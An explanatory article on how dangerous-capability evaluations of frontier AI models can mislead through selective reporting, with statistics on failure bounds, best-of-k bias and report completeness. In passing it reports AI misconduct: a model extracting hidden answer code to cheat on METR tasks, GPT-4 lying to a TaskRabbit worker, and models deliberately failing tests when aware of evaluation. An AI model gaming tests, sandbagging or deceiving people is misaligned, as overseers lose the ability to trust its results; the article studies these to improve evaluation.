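# Establishing Dangerous Capabilities of AI Systems Without Selective or Omitted Results

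## What a dangerous capability test can show

A dangerous capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers and governments run these tests mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The tests usually cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, computer intrusion, and autonomous behaviour that humans might fail to control. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. The public sees the results mostly in the model report (also called a system card or model card), which is the developer's own account of the model's testing.

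Selective reporting means publishing some results and not others because of what they show. A developer that writes its own report can do this, and so can an outside evaluator or a government. How badly it misleads readers depends on what a single result can establish, and a success and a failure provide very different kinds of evidence.

### Kinds of test and who runs them

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the main testing methods. The method that takes the fewest resources is a set of questions. A language model grades the answers against expert-written rubrics, so an evaluator can cover many topics in days. AISI warns against making strong claims from these scores alone, since answering questions does not mirror real use.

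In an agent task, the evaluator gives the model tools and a goal, and the model works through the steps alone. Many agent tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system, and software can check whether it did. A cyber range uses a whole simulated network, where the model has to chain dozens of steps across several machines.

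Other tests need people. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. This gives deeper insight but costs more, and AISI notes that each scenario usually gets only one trial. Human uplift trials give people harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task and compare those who have the model with those who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

Developers test their own models. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that also test those models or review the developers' evidence. Some are government bodies, such as the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The two jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives success rates with 95% confidence intervals. Others are nonprofits, such as METR, which studies autonomous AI systems, and SecureBio, which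 tests biological capabilities. The field is small. One estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* puts it at a few dozen organisations worldwide.

### From a score to a release decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training build and use a biological weapon.

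The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry account of current practice, describes how developers decide whether a model's capabilities are dangerous. A developer may first compare the new model's scores with those of an older model it has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer can stop testing. If not, it tests for "bottlenecks", skills that experts think an attacker would lack without help, such as laboratory technique. If no bottleneck remains, the developer can have novices act out a substantial part of the attack, with and without the model. Real assessments are less orderly, but the published frameworks share this logic.

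The pre-mitigation result, which comes from a model without safeguards such as refusal training and output filters, matters most at this stage. A model that stays below the threshold without these safeguards needs no extra ones. Anthropic arranged its system card for Claude Mythos Preview along these lines, with sections for separate threat models and a note on how the company made its key autonomy threshold measurable.

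Negative results are the most consequential, because in this sequence a developer releases a model without extra safeguards only if the model has failed, or scored low, on some task or test.

### One success against twenty failures

When a model completes a task, it has shown that it has the ability, provided that it wasn't given the answer and the scoring was correct. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much. No number of later failures overturns the finding.

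Failures work differently. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. An evaluator who has seen nothing but failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of p for which that chance is below 5%. The largest value left is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived the same expression for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a side effect and warned against concluding from such a trial that the drug is harmless. For 20 attempts the formula gives 13.9%, so a model that failed every time may still succeed about one time in seven.

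A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95^20). In the other 36% of cases, the evaluator sees 20 failures from a model that has the capability.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still possible (95% confidence) | Chance that a model with a 5% rate would have succeeded at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 23% |
| 10 | 26% | 40% |
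| 20 | 14% | 64% |
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 299 | 1% | over 99.9% |

These bounds account only for chance. If a broken tool in the test environment causes all 20 failures, they provide about as much evidence as one. The rate in the table applies only to the set-up, prompts and budget used in the test. If the evaluator put little effort into bringing out the model's full ability (known as elicitation), the bound covers only what a user making similarly little effort would get.

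A test that elicits no harmful output can still be informative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab, calculates how much a clean result on 520 test prompts should change a reader's mind. When comparing a model that produces harmful output 1% of the time with one that does so 0.5% of the time, the clean result shifts the odds towards the safer model by a factor of about 14. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. A clean result is therefore good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones. Catastrophic misuse may well be among the rare ones, although nobody has measured the rates.

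Tasks with many steps add a further difficulty, because an attacker can try again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a test published by Phuong and colleagues in 2024, in which two Gemini models each failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones in a single task. The paper calculates how many tries at individual milestones a deployed model could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Based on each model's forty failures, the number is at least 169 if every failed try sends the model back to the beginning, but 10 if the model keeps its progress. Both figures assume that a deployed model does no better at each milestone than it did from the evaluators' prepared starting points, and the test can't show whether that is true.

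### Three attempts in ten

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish it. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes.

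Those three completions show that the model could complete the takeover. Nearly every other conclusion depends on the number of attempts, which was ten. Three successes in three attempts would suggest that the model usually succeeds, while three in 300 would suggest a success rate of about 1%. Three in ten gives an exact 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 65% for the true rate. A headline that a model "completed a network takeover" would be true in all these cases.

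The number of attempts also affects whether a test detects a capability at all. If a model's true success rate is 30%, an evaluator with time for one attempt would miss the capability 70% of the time, and an evaluator with time for three would miss it 34% of the time. The published finding would then be "did not complete", even though the model and network are the same as in a test that detects the capability.

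AISI's run counts also let a reader check the word "first". Several older models on the same chart had only five attempts at the full token budget. Five failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%, which is higher than Mythos Preview's, so the completions alone could not prove that it was better than those models. The step counts better support the ranking, since no older model averaged more than 16 of 32 steps.

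Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI said that this did not necessarily show weakness against industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. The April post doesn't give the number of attempts. By May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had reported results for a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model after further development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, since two equally able versions would differ by that much about one time in four. But on Cooling Tower, the reported result had changed from failing the range to being able to finish it, under the same model name.

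### "Can", "reliably" and "cannot"

Three claims about a model each need separate evidence: that it can do something, that it does it reliably, and that it cannot do it. Readers of model reports tend to confuse them.

One valid success is enough to show that a model can do something, provided that the evaluator describes the conditions. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models broke in with their cyber safeguards disabled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the designers had intended them to take over the outer machines first, but a router misconfiguration let them reach protected services without doing so. The success is real, but the task was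 somewhat easier than the one AISI designed, and readers know this only because AISI published the flaw.

Showing that a model succeeds reliably takes many attempts and a count of the failures. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. By the zero-success formula applied in reverse, 12 out of 12 supports a true success rate of at least 78%, which is strong but still leaves room for a model that fails one time in five. AISI said that GPT-6 Astra succeeded "in every completed run", so readers also need to know how many runs did not complete, and why. Reliability on one network also does not carry over to others. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautioned against reading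 the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

Models can often solve many more tasks at least once than they can solve reliably. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary banking work, gave each model eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, the model listed as Grok solved 22 tasks at least once but solved no task all eight times. A developer could accurately report this result as 88% or 0%, depending on whether it counted tasks solved at least once or tasks solved every time.

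Whether a model has to succeed reliably or only occasionally to be dangerous depends on the harm. A hacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one success, and a median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so a 30% success rate is hardly an obstacle. Someone whose first failed attempt would bring the police, or use up months of laboratory work, needs a model that is right nearly every time.

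The claim that a model cannot do something dangerous is the hardest to establish, and release decisions rely on it most. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no test of observed behaviour can establish it, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether evaluators have found the best prompts, tools and further training. A model might also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and fail on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for misuse by people, where evaluators only need to find what an attacker could get out of the model, not everything it could ever do. This might be feasible if the evaluators are more skilled than the attackers and have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training. They doubt that current tests meet this standard, and the exception no longer applies once someone steals or publishes the model's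 weights, the files that contain the trained model.

A test can therefore support the claim that a system "cannot" do something only in a narrow sense. It can show that a given number of attempts, with a given amount of effort on particular tasks, all failed, and that the true success rate under those conditions is probably below a certain figure. AISI takes a similar view of its own work, and considers the science too young for an outside test to certify a system as safe.

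### Who gains from which result

A reassuring result most directly benefits the developer, which can release the model on schedule and avoid the cost of stronger safeguards. An outside evaluator may also have an indirect interest in such a result. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

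Alarming results can also benefit some parties, including the developer, because a model that is dangerous at hacking is also impressive at programming. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it presented the model as dangerous enough to justify an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records the sceptics' charge that the company was exaggerating. Competitors gain when a rival's model looks unsafe. Safety organisations and security agencies can gain attention and funding from a frightening finding, and a government that tests a foreign company's model has its own interests in the outcome.

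Anthropic had commercial reasons both to play up and to play down what Mythos Preview could do. An outsider cannot tell from the published number which reason was stronger, so it is hard to correct for bias by discounting every result in the same direction.

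## How choosing among results changes the finding

An evaluator makes many choices before publishing a score, and each one can raise or lower it. If someone makes these choices based on the results, the overall finding can be wrong even when every number in the model report is accurate.

### Eight things to choose

| Choice | To make a model look safer | To make a model look more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
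| Test | Report the tests it did badly on | Report the tests it did well on |
| Model version | Test an early or weaker version | Test a stronger version than the public will get |
| Prompt and tools | Use a plain prompt and few tools | Report the best of many set-ups, or give hints |
| Number of attempts | Allow one attempt per task | Allow many and count any success |
| Scoring rule | Count only complete, unaided solutions | Count partial progress or exploited loopholes |
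| Stopping point | Stop after a run of failures | Continue until something works |
| Comparison group | Compare with well-equipped people or a strong older model | Compare with people who have little help |
| Publication | Leave out the alarming result | Leave out the reassuring result |

The choice of version includes whether the model has its safeguards on, which separates post-mitigation from pre-mitigation results.

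None of these choices is selective reporting in itself. An evaluator has to choose a prompt and decide when to stop testing, and if they make these choices before any results exist (pre-registration), the results can't influence them. Some choices made after seeing results are legitimate too. An evaluator who tries twenty prompts and keeps the best one is doing what good elicitation requires, although that prompt's score will probably be a little too high.

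### The lowest of ten scores

Suppose that a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that can solve at least 25% of a certain kind of hacking task. The new model's true success rate is 30%, so it is over the threshold. The developer tests it on 50 tasks. The score will vary by chance, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.065,

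or about 6.5 percentage points. A single honest run will come out below 25% about 22% of the time.

Now suppose that the developer runs the test ten times, with fresh tasks each time, and publishes only the lowest score. Let F(x) be the chance that one run scores x or less. All k runs score above x with probability (1 − F(x))^k, so the chance that the lowest score is x or less is

1 − (1 − F(x))^k.

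For the highest score, the equivalent chance is F(x)^k. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard error σ, then on average

lowest of k = μ − a_k σ, and highest of k = μ + a_k σ,

where a_k is the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten runs a_k is 1.54, so the lowest score will on average be about 30 − 1.54 × 6.5 = 20%. The model now looks safely below the threshold.

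| Runs (k) | Average lowest score | Average highest score | Chance that the lowest is below 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 22% |
| 2 | 26% | 34% | 40% |
| 5 | 22% | 38% | 72% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% | 92% |
| 20 | 18% | 42% | 99% |

The first few extra runs cause most of the bias from choosing among results. A larger test reduces it. With 500 tasks, the standard error falls to about 2 points and the lowest of ten scores averages 27%, which is still over the threshold.

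Selecting the highest score can also make a model appear more capable than it is. A model with a true rate of 20% is below the threshold, but the highest of ten scores will average about 29%, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will exceed 25%. A competitor or campaigner who published only the highest score would be reporting a real result that supports the wrong conclusion.

Readers need to know how many runs the published result was chosen from. To rule out a true success rate of 25% or more at 95% confidence, a model tested once on 50 tasks must solve no more than 7. If the published run is the lowest of ten, the model must solve no more than 4 in that run. A published score of 10 out of 50 is too high to rule out a 25% rate in either case, so the result isn't reassuring even if the developer hid no other runs.

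### Runs that share their errors

Ten runs of a model on the same 50 tasks are not independent. If those tasks happen to suit the model, all ten scores will be too high. Ten versions of one model are not independent either, because they tend to get the same tasks right and wrong.

A simple way to describe this is to split the chance error into a shared part, Z, and a part that is new in each run, e:

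score = μ + σ(√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × e).

Here ρ is the correlation between any two runs, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Z moves every score by the same amount, so it makes no difference to which score is lowest. Only the new part gives the developer anything to choose from, and the average lowest score becomes

μ − a_k σ √(1 − ρ).

In the worked example, the lowest of ten scores averages 20% when the scores are uncorrelated, 23% when their correlation (ρ) is 0.5, and 27% when ρ is 0.9. That average equals the 25% threshold when ρ is about 0.75. When ρ is 1, all ten scores are the same, so choosing among them has no effect. But correlation doesn't make any single score more accurate. If the 50 tasks happen to be unusually easy or hard, repeating the test on them a hundred times won't remove that error.

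### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The best-known case of selection among model versions comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popularity rather than danger. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private Meta variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

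Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. As an experiment, they entered the same model twice without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the difference between the two identical copies' scores is ordinary noise because their error margins overlap. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that keeps the higher score benefits from the noise. Arena also rejected the simulation-based claim that private testing can raise a score by 100 points or more, since the researchers had chosen the spread of scores themselves. The simulation is weak evidence in any case, because Singh and colleagues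 give a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

Arena estimates that a score gains about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain fades to nothing as new visitors vote on the published model. Its best argument is that fresh votes remove the part of a score that came from luck. Arena said that if more than ten models had been in private testing at once, it would label scores "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. A dangerous capability result in a model report isn't corrected this way unless somebody repeats the test.

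Arena also argued that a developer who picks its best variant does end up with a better model. In safety testing, the equivalent would be a developer that tests ten versions for hacking ability and releases the one with the lowest score. That score would partly reflect weaker hacking ability, and only the part due to luck would mislead. But if the developer released a different version from the one it tested, the score might be poor evidence about the model people use. Singh and colleagues note that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to match the one on sale.

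### How many hidden variants a result can survive

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tried or how similar they were. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before a published lead stops being good evidence, without estimating the actual number or similarity.

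In one model, a developer privately scores k variants and submits the highest, and the leaderboard shows that variant's lead over a competitor. The hypothesis being tested is that none of the k variants is truly better than the competitor. Two correlations matter: ρ_w, between variants from the same developer, and ρ_b, between a variant and the competitor. Luck that affects every model equally, such as an easy set of questions, cancels out in the difference between two scores.

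The resulting curve shows the largest number of variants, k, that the developer could have tried with the lead still counting as evidence at the 5% level, for each minimum correlation between variants, ρ_w, that a reader is willing to assume. For example, a value of 17 at ρ_w = 0.56 would mean that the lead still counts as evidence if the developer tried no more than 17 variants and every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56. Yang and Chen use Meta's 27 variants as a reference point. Across the correlations they consider, 27 correlated variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

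The paper applied this analysis to 394 leads between neighbouring models on a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only 3 passed an ordinary statistical test with no allowance for hidden selection. Under the paper's main model, with an allowance for 27 variants and a ρ_w of at least 0.56, two of those three failed. The model's assumptions did not hold for the third, so it gave no result, but that lead did pass a Bonferroni correction, a cruder method that assumes nothing about correlation. Hidden selection was therefore a minor problem for this leaderboard, because nearly all the leads were too small to pass even the ordinary test.

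The paper also shows how easy it is to use the wrong correlation. Five variants of one small model agreed on most individual questions, with a correlation of 0.90. The leaderboard ranks by average scores, however, and the variants' average scores on two tests had a correlation of only 0.46, because the smaller test, with 1,319 maths questions, accounted for 91% of the chance variation. In the formula above, a correlation of 0.90 leaves 32% of the selection effect, while 0.46 leaves 73%. The lower correlation depends on an assumption about sampling, and rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the larger test instead of single questions.

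They don't accuse any developer of hidden testing, and they had no data on private variants. Their method also assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants in advance, so it doesn't cover a developer that builds each new variant in response to the last one's score.

### Choosing the prompt

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores are inflated when an evaluator searches for a good prompt and then reports its score on the same questions used to choose it. The study tested eleven small open models on maths and law, using two search methods. The chosen prompt's score was too high by 1 to 3 percentage points on average, although part of this gap arises because the reference score is an average over the shortlisted prompts.

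An error of that size can still reverse a conclusion. One model, Yi-1.5, scored 19.6% on maths with its default prompt. The best prompt found in a search scored 21.4%, but its reference score was 19.3%, slightly worse than the default. In 67 of all 176 comparisons, reporting the best prompt's score gave the wrong answer about whether the search had helped. Choosing prompts on one part of the questions and scoring them on the rest gave the wrong answer in 9.

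Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities should search hard for the best set-up and then score it on fresh tasks. Using the default prompt to avoid selection bias would usually be a mistake, because a bad prompt can lower the score by far more than three points. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites earlier work in which formatting alone changed accuracy by 76 points.

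### When to stop and what to compare with

An evaluator can bias a result by choosing when to stop testing, even if the report lists every task and outcome. Suppose again that the model's true success rate is 30%, and that the evaluator checks the running score after every ten tasks. The evaluator stops as soon as the score is below 25%, and otherwise continues to 50 tasks. The final score will be below the threshold 52% of the time, compared with 22% if the evaluator always ran all 50 tasks. Readers therefore need to know why the test ended when it did. Stopping as soon as the score looked alarming would produce the opposite bias.

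The choice of comparison group matters most in human uplift trials. Suppose 40% of novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help, 30% with internet search and 10% with only a textbook. The model's uplift is 10 percentage points if the control group uses internet search and 30 if it uses only a textbook. The choice also matters when the baseline is an older model. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of several older models it has judged safe, the new model is more likely to score below it and so avoid further testing.

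### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

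| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The same runs gave estimates of 11.3 hours and 270 hours, which differ by a factor of more than 20. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would look like an enormous leap.

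Each rule for scoring these attempts has a flaw. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it avoided. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is also a skill relevant to hacking, but the standard rule scores it as zero.

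OpenAI could have accurately quoted 11.3 hours, and a critic could have accurately quoted 270. METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

Scoring choices are harder to see when a language model does the grading. Messing analysed 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark, each graded by three models. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between graders about particular responses added 16.7%. The wording of the grading prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Adding questions does not reduce the error from the choice of grader. Someone who tried several graders and kept the most convenient one could change the result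 considerably, and a confidence interval based only on the number of questions would not show this.

### The striking example

When researchers select results that make a model look dangerous, they often rely on one memorable story. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises this habit in research on "scheming", in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. All twelve researchers behind the paper were at AISI.

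They compare this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. In the terms used above, researchers published the best of k without recording k, the number of combinations the animals had produced, or asking how often a good one would turn up by chance. The field collapsed after Herb Terrace recorded every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

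Summerfield and colleagues take their main AI example from the GPT-4 system card. It describes the model trying to hire a worker on the TaskRabbit website to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely telling the worker that it was blind. Retellings seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also object to missing control conditions. For example, one study of models that cheat at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though the model might simply have played badly. They recommend that researchers report how often a behaviour occurred and under what circumstances, include proper controls, and consider pre-registration.

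One valid success is enough to show that a model can do something, even if it fails on other attempts, and people who worry about the worst case need to know about that success even if it is rare. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal possible risks and that capability alone creates some danger. Their objection to relying on anecdotes is strongest against claims about propensity, meaning what a model tends to do without being told to. Those claims are about frequency, so an example can't support them without a count.

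A single success shows that a model has a capability only if the success is genuine. If 1% of attempts produce a false success, perhaps because of a grading error or a hint in the prompt, a model with no ability has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success in 100 attempts, and an eager researcher would publish that one. Reporting the number of attempts helps readers judge this risk, but the surest check is to examine the success itself and try to repeat it. Outsiders can do neither for the TaskRabbit story, in which GPT-4 told a useful lie, because the prompts and transcript are not public. They therefore don't know how much help the model had.

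## What developers' published reports leave out

To measure how much model reports leave out, researchers first needed a list of what a complete one would contain.

### STREAM, a checklist for test reports

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up such a list for chemical and biological tests that use a fixed set of questions or tasks. The name stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The team came mainly from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Three members separately extended an earlier checklist and then merged their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 outside experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Five people also used a near-final version to score two real model reports, and the team clarified the wording in response.

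STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Number of criteria | Examples of what the developer must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which kind of attack the test relates to, and a sample question |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards in place, the prompts and tools |
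| Performance | 3 | The average or best score, the margin of error, the number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | How well people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, and what evidence would have changed it |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no single test has to meet all 28. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. For example, it earns half a point for stating whether a test score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a capability. For the full point, it must give the score ranges, justify them and say whether the developer set them before or after running the test.

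The details have to appear in the model report itself, even if they are public elsewhere. A developer can withhold sensitive details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body makes a statement about them.

Several of STREAM's 28 criteria cover choices that can bias a result, such as the model version, the number of runs and the comparison group. But they apply only to the tests a developer publishes, and none requires a list of every test it ran. A developer could run ten tests, document only the most reassuring one and still get full marks for how it reported that test. STREAM also doesn't rate the quality of the tests, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can comply even if its tests are badly flawed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system for summarising published test results, comes with a similar warning about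 its completeness scores.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers helped write STREAM. Usually, two of them scored each test separately, then the whole group settled any disagreements and invited the companies to comment. The developers published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed.

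For 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one report met the minimum for at least one test. Eight of those 16 were fully met at least once. No report met the minimum for any of the remaining seven criteria. Individual reports did much worse than this combined result.

| | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable criteria at least partly met | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 on any test | At most 5 of 19 on any test |
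| Human expert score on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled margin of error on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Sample question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Specific results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

Some of these gaps greatly affected what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and showed that it was somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison isn't exact for the virology test, because the experts had answered a harder version. Still, someone who read only Google's report wouldn't know that the model had reached expert level on any test.

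OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test. It used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version may have hidden the new model's progress. OpenAI did state which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so this is poor evidence that OpenAI concealed anything. But OpenAI didn't warn readers in the report that the choice of version could affect the comparison.

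Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. The report gave no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan an attack, which made the score hard to interpret.

Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little to compare. The results therefore probably overstate how complete reports were across the industry in spring 2025. The researchers had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

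### Results with and without safeguards

A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may or may not be able to answer it without safeguards. If a developer tests only the version with safeguards, readers can't tell from these post-mitigation results whether the model has that ability.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) surveyed developers' reports on models from 2024. OpenAI gave both pre- and post-mitigation results for o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, without specifying how often it still refused, and gave no post-mitigation results. Google's dangerous capability results for Gemini 1.5 came only from versions with safeguards, although customers could remove those safeguards by training the model further on their own data. Meta publicly described its weapons testing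 for Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, without specifying the version tested. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for its V3 model, and Alibaba's brief safety test of Qwen-2 didn't cover dangerous capabilities of this kind.

Bowen and colleagues then used four models to show why both figures matter. They estimated what each model knew with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which were mild enough that the models rarely refused to answer. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

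| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Share of dangerous requests answered | Implied score if refusals count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | About 9% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | About 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | About 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | About 6% |

The last column is an illustration, not one of the study's results. It multiplies the share of dangerous questions a model answers (c) by the share of those answers that are correct (a). It uses the middle of each range and assumes that accuracy is the same on both sets of questions. On this measure, o1 looks similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 was far more accurate on chemistry questions. Someone who got past o1's refusals could raise its score from about 9% to over 70%.

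The test had only 39 requests, so the difference between complying with 10% and 15% of them is two requests. That is too small a difference to rank the three more cautious models, though the study can distinguish them from GPT-4o, which complied with about half.

Bowen and colleagues considered the objection that a developer needs only one convincing argument for safety, either that the model lacks the capability or that its safeguards reliably block it. They replied that testing both also helps a developer prepare, since weak safeguards on a harmless model may become a problem with its more capable successor. This is a good reason to test the safeguards, but the objection is right that a model with no dangerous capability can be released without them. A developer that reports only post-mitigation results has a weaker argument, because it fails if users bypass the safeguards or someone steals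 the model.

Practice has improved since then. By June 2026, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had all reported testing versions of their models without the usual refusals for at least some risks, and OpenAI had given outside researchers versions that refused less often.

### Conclusions that the scores did not support

In mid-2025, critics complained that companies were drawing conclusions that did not follow from their published results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had matched or beaten experts on the biological and chemical tests, but Google placed it below its early-warning threshold for those risks, as recorded in late 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. OpenAI's o3 had matched or beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI concluded that it was close to being able to help novices create known biological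 threats and not yet able to do so.

These conclusions may have been correct. Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, so a model could outscore experts and still be of little use to a novice. The critics complained that the companies hadn't made this argument in enough detail for anyone to check, or explained what scores would have changed their minds. Reed and colleagues found the same gap in all three reports. They noted that OpenAI had set "indicative thresholds" internally and that Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests. But readers still couldn't tell what combination of results would have led either company to a different overall conclusion.

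### What had changed by June 2026

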